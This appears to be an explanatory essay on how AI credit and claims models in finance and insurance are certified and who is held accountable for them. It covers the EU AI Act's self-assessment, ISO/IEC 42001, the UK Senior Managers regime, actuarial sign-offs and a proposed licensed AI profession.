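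The Act mostly reserves outside assessment for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products like medical devices that already need it. According to the preamble, professional certifiers have experience of product safety, and systems like credit models involve different risks. An organisation that certifies lifts can test a brake but has no obvious way to judge whether a lender should count seasonal workers who pay late as defaulters. The preamble limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and the European Commission can require it more widely later if internal control works badly and enough qualified assessors exist.

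Under the Commission's original 2021 proposal, supervisors would have assessed a bank's credit model during their regular review of the bank, but the final Act dropped this.

Suppose a software company sells a credit model to lenders. It has to confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the model does too, and that it really developed the model as the documentation describes. The main documents are:

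- technical documentation on the model's purpose, design and data, with signed test reports and an assessment of the human oversight the model needs;
- instructions for the lenders;
- a plan for monitoring the model after its sale;
- a signed declaration of conformity, in which the company takes sole responsibility for the claim that the model complies.

The company then adds the CE mark, registers the model in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the model. A bank that builds its own model can rely on its existing governance rules for most of the quality management system.

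The Act does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write more detailed standards. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The draft that covers human oversight, logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, was still unfinished when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Until the Commission cites a final version, providers have to interpret the oversight requirements themselves.

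Human oversight is also hard to certify because a certificate gives a yes-or-no answer. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) puts human oversight first among its general requirements but warns that ethical questions rarely have yes-or-no answers and that minimum requirements depend on the context. Five minutes might be plenty for reviewing a £200 loan application but far too little for a disputed house fire claim. A standard that covers both will probably require firms to choose a suitable review time and record their reasons.

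### The case for and against self-assessment

Outside assessment would be slow, and lenders change their models often. If an assessor needed four months and a lender substantially modified its model every quarter, each assessment would be out of date before it was finished. The provider also knows the model best and has reason to be careful, since Corrêa and Mönig put the maximum fine for most violations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against banks and insurers, so the officials handling a case should already know the firm.

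The company that signs the declaration of conformity also wants to sell the model. Internal control does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, so the data scientist who chose the wrong definition of default may also confirm that the data is suitable. A supervisor can demand the documents later, but by then the model may have refused thousands of applicants. The CE mark gives those applicants little protection, because careless providers can use it too.

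Self-assessment is easier to defend at a bank, which has independent validators and a supervisor, than at a small software company, which may have neither. The bank's validators can carry out the assessment, and a lender that buys a model can ask for an independent validation report before signing the contract.

Supervisors could also check whether internal control works by reassessing a random sample of self-assessed systems. If they examined 59 and found no serious fault, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 such systems had a serious fault they could detect.

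The UK has no equivalent of the CE mark for credit models. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, recommends that the regulator develop its own ability to assess AI models but not become a certifier.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify against it

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a firm manages AI. The international standard, published in December 2023, requires a firm to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, set objectives, make sure staff are competent, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Senior managers have to review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm can leave some out if it explains why.

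The standard is voluntary. Mills observes that firms often turn to ISO and to NIST, the US standards agency, because national and international frameworks are incomplete. The certificate does not replace an EU conformity assessment, which covers a specific system.

Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, and the firm pays them. Their auditors first read the firm's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

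Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for these certification bodies, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An audit team needs to understand management systems, AI technology, its risks and effects on people, and the relevant law. The general standard also calls for knowledge of the client's business sector. Team members can divide this knowledge among themselves, but someone who knows the insurance business does not necessarily know claims.

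Suppose the home insurer earns the certificate. It has an AI policy, a named owner for its claims model and a completed impact assessment. It checks accuracy every quarter against a target of 95%, and the last four results were all above 96%. The certifier's auditors read the minutes, interview the owner and find no problems.

But the model often misclassifies water damage. The insurer measures accuracy against old files, many of which recorded burst pipes as seepage. An experienced handler compares 400 recent water claims with the repairers' original reports and finds that the model got 72 of them wrong, or 18%. The auditors have not necessarily made a mistake, because the standard requires the insurer to choose how to measure performance and act on the results, but sets no minimum accuracy for a claims model.

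The certificate still has some value because, once the handler reports the 72 errors, the insurer's procedures require someone to find the cause and correct the test. An insurer without such procedures might not act on her report.

A certificate should give a customer little reassurance if insurers with poor claims models earn it almost as easily as the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 insurers have poor models, and 14 of those 20 earn the certificate, along with 72 of the other 80. Then 14 of the 86 certified insurers, or 16%, have poor models, compared with 20% of all insurers. The customer should also check the certificate's scope, since an insurer could certify the management of its chatbot and leave out claims.

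### Senior managers and certified staff in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis, and makes named people accountable for what financial firms do. A senior manager needs the regulator's approval before starting the job and has a written statement of responsibilities. Below that level, the firm itself must certify that staff whose roles could cause significant harm are "fit and proper", and renew each certificate every year. The FCA's list of such roles includes approving and monitoring trading algorithms, but has no specific entry for approving credit or claims models.

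The UK government intends to remove the certification requirement from legislation and let regulators replace it with something lighter. A large majority of respondents to its consultation supported this, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Several called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. A small minority thought it reinforced a culture of accountability below senior managers. Many of the 58 respondents were firms or trade associations with an interest in cutting costs. Their complaint is still plausible, because a manager who must recertify hundreds of people each year will probably not look closely at most of them.

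Senior managers will remain personally accountable. The regulator can punish a manager if the firm broke a rule in her area of responsibility and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. As PA Consulting points out, the regime has always allowed for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, provided that the manager oversees them and can show that she does.

In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly. The bank had relied on assurances from the supplier without adequately checking whether the supplier's subcontractors were ready. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's word that an update is safe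 could be in a similar position.

### Actuarial opinions and officers' attestations

In the United States, the board of a property and casualty insurer appoints an actuary, who signs an annual opinion on whether the insurer's reserves, the money set aside for unpaid claims, are reasonable. The actuary can also say that the reserves are too low or too high, qualify the opinion, or decline to give one.

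Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company must certify its financial reports and state that they are responsible for the controls behind them. Colorado's rules on insurers' use of external data and algorithms require an annual compliance report with an officer's signed attestation.

| Signer | What the signer must know | What the signer may delegate | What the signer risks |
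|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior manager | Enough about the area to judge whether its controls work | Tasks, to suitable people whose work the manager oversees | A fine, a public reprimand or a ban |
| US insurer's appointed actuary | Reserving methods and the insurer's business, with suitable qualifications and experience | Preparing data and parts of the analysis, with disclosure where the actuary relies on others | Professional discipline, up to expulsion, and lawsuits |
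| Chief executive or finance chief of a listed US company | The contents of the report and the state of the controls | Gathering evidence, often with signed statements from junior managers | Civil penalties, and up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report |

A signed opinion covers only what the signer was asked to judge. Suppose a US home insurer's AI wrongly refuses 300 water damage claims worth $4,000 each. The insurer sets aside nothing for them, so if the customers later win, its reserves will be $1.2 million too low. An actuary who treats $10 million as a material error could still correctly conclude that the reserves are reasonable, even though 300 families have not been paid for the damage. To protect those families, someone would have to sign an opinion on the refusals.

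### Responsibility when AI acts with more autonomy

Mills describes five roles that people can have as AI becomes more autonomous and assesses how well the senior managers regime would work for each.

| Person's role | Example at the home insurer | Mills's view of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A handler asks for a summary of a file | Clear |
| Collaborator | A handler and the AI plan a complicated settlement together | Clear |
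| Consultant | The AI recommends a refusal and a handler decides | Clear, but people may need to challenge the AI |
| Approver | The AI prepares a payment and a handler authorises it | Clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI pays small claims within limits while a manager monitors the results | Clear in principle, but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

A person's formal role does not always show how much control she has. A claims handler who decides each refusal in 72 seconds may have less control than a manager who never sees individual claims but has set a sensible daily cap and can stop the system.

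No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change the basic model of accountability. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review found the UK's principles-based framework a credible foundation for a financial system that uses AI. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the regime was designed with humans in mind, and that how it applies becomes "far less clear" when software deals with a customer.

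Mills likewise warns that opaque systems whose behaviour drifts could leave the regulator unable to identify who was responsible in practice. Suppose a vendor updates the insurer's claims agent, and wrongful refusals double for nine days. The head of operations bought the agent, the head of claims relied on it, and the chief risk officer approved the controls, so each can blame the other two or the vendor.

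The insurer can prevent much of this by assigning responsibilities in advance. The head of operations could be responsible for making sure the insurer is told of every update, and the head of claims for checking the refusal rate each morning and stopping the agent if it jumps. If the agent wrongly refused claims for nine days, the regulator would know whom to ask about the check on the second morning. The government also plans to remove detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation, which is a little awkward, although regulators can put their own requirements in their rulebooks.

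Firms told Mills they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they have taken them. Mills also suggests that more explainable models and better testing tools could make those steps easier to take, and argues that personal accountability may restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of rapid growth.

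In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm (Freshfields, *From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026). The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they did little to clarify its expectations (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

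In November, the FCA published guidance on AI agents. It mainly concerns agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA also reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That principle is right, but a head of claims can't determine from it whether checking 100 of an agent's decisions each week would be a reasonable step or a negligent one.

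Uncertainty about liability may also keep people in the loop for longer. Freshfields cites Mills's point that a firm that cannot allocate responsibility for losses caused by another company's agent will probably insist on human confirmation at each step of a transaction.

### The proposal for an AI profession

Senior managers answer for AI systems that they may not understand, while the people who build the systems usually have no professional licence that could be revoked. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new profession to address this problem. The law would require a licensed "AI Architect" to approve certain AI systems before use and after substantial changes. Most programmers would not need a licence.

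An AI Architect would check the data, keep up with technical developments and approve the explanations people receive. She would have to carry insurance against negligence claims. A professional body could discipline her, and a court could strike her off the register. Her professional duties would outrank her employer's instructions, as a company solicitor's do, and her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for carrying them out.

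The protection from dismissal is the most attractive part. A company can ignore its head of AI ethics or abolish the job, but it would find it much harder to launch a system without a legally required independent signature.

To show that the idea is not unusual, NiFhaolain and colleagues examined Ireland's 229 regulated professions and found 69 that require professional indemnity insurance. All 69, which include estate agents, involve risks to people's health, safety or rights. It is strange that estate agents need this insurance but people who build systems that decide thousands of mortgages do not. The comparison does not show that licensing works, though, because the researchers did not measure whether regulation had made these professions more careful.

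An AI Architect's error could also affect every customer, whereas a doctor's error usually harms one patient. If a system she approved wrongly refused 2% of 50,000 claims worth £3,000 each, customers would lose £3 million in a year. Her insurer would charge a high premium, cap its cover, or do both.

Defining the profession's work would be hard too. Every Canadian province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but regulating the work itself has been difficult because it overlaps with ordinary software development. In finance, an AI Architect might know a great deal about neural networks but nothing about insured risks such as burst pipes. NiFhaolain and colleagues expect specialisms to develop, as they did in medicine, but that could take decades.

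Extending the duties of existing professions would be quicker than creating a new one. Actuaries already have exams, disciplinary bodies and standards on modelling, and they understand insurance. Auditors know how to test controls and accountants know how to trace figures, though many would need training in AI. A regulator could require an insurer's actuary to sign an opinion on its pricing and claims models next year.

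But few actuaries work on bank lending, and an actuary who has spent her career on reserves may know little about language models. Existing professions would also gain work and fees from the extension, so regulators shouldn't rely on their claims to be competent. Voluntary schemes for certifying data scientists, such as those of the UK's Royal Statistical Society, could fill part of the gap, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a launch.

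For insurers, extending actuaries' duties seems better than creating a new licence, with a claims expert countersigning opinions on claims systems. Banks have no obvious equivalent to actuaries, so the argument for a new licence is stronger there, perhaps for the validators who approve high-risk credit models. In both cases, legislators could adopt the proposal's protection from dismissal without creating a new profession.

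### Whether signing makes people more careful

All these arrangements assume that people take more care when they have to sign. In the best-known experiment on signatures, a 2012 paper reported that a car insurer's customers gave more honest mileage figures if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce the general effect, other researchers showed that the car insurance data had been fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. The paper concerned where people sign, so these problems do not show that signatures are useless, but it should not be cited as evidence that they work.

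Studies of auditors are more relevant. In the UK, the partner in charge of a company's audit has had to sign the report by name since about 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation afterwards, auditors qualified their reports more often, and audit fees rose. The change came soon after the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more careful anyway.

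Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar Dutch rule and found no improvement in audit quality. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little sign of an effect from a US rule that required audit firms to disclose the partner's name but did not require a personal signature. These partners were already liable for bad work, so a name or signature may have added little.

For actuaries, the most useful evidence is about who signs off on an insurer's reserves. Earlier research found that financially weak US insurers tended to set their reserves too low. Gaver and Paterson (2001) found that this tendency almost disappeared when the auditor and the actuary both came from one of the six largest accounting firms. Insurers choose their own auditors and actuaries, so the more honest insurers may have chosen stricter firms, but the result still gives some support to having two reputable signers.

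Most of the evidence on senior managers comes from asking people. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms said that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but few firms would tell their regulator otherwise. Fines for individual managers are rare. If a manager thinks she has a 1% chance of a fine like the one in the TSB case, its expected cost to her is about £800, which is small compared with a bonus for launching on time. She probably worries more about never working in banking again.

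Fear of punishment can also make a signer too cautious. She may lose her licence if she approves a bad system, but nobody will discipline her for blocking one that would have corrected hundreds of wrongful refusals. She may also spend her time collecting signed assurances from junior staff, who then collect them from the vendor.

An insurer could test whether its reviewers catch more errors when their names appear on decisions. It could randomly choose half of the refusals, print the reviewer's name on those letters to customers, tell reviewers which ones before they decide, and plant 200 errors in each half. If reviewers caught 62% of the errors in the unsigned half and 72% in the signed half, the difference would be just large enough that it would be unlikely to arise by chance. The insurer should also count the correct refusals that reviewers reversed, in case signing only made them more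 nervous about refusing.
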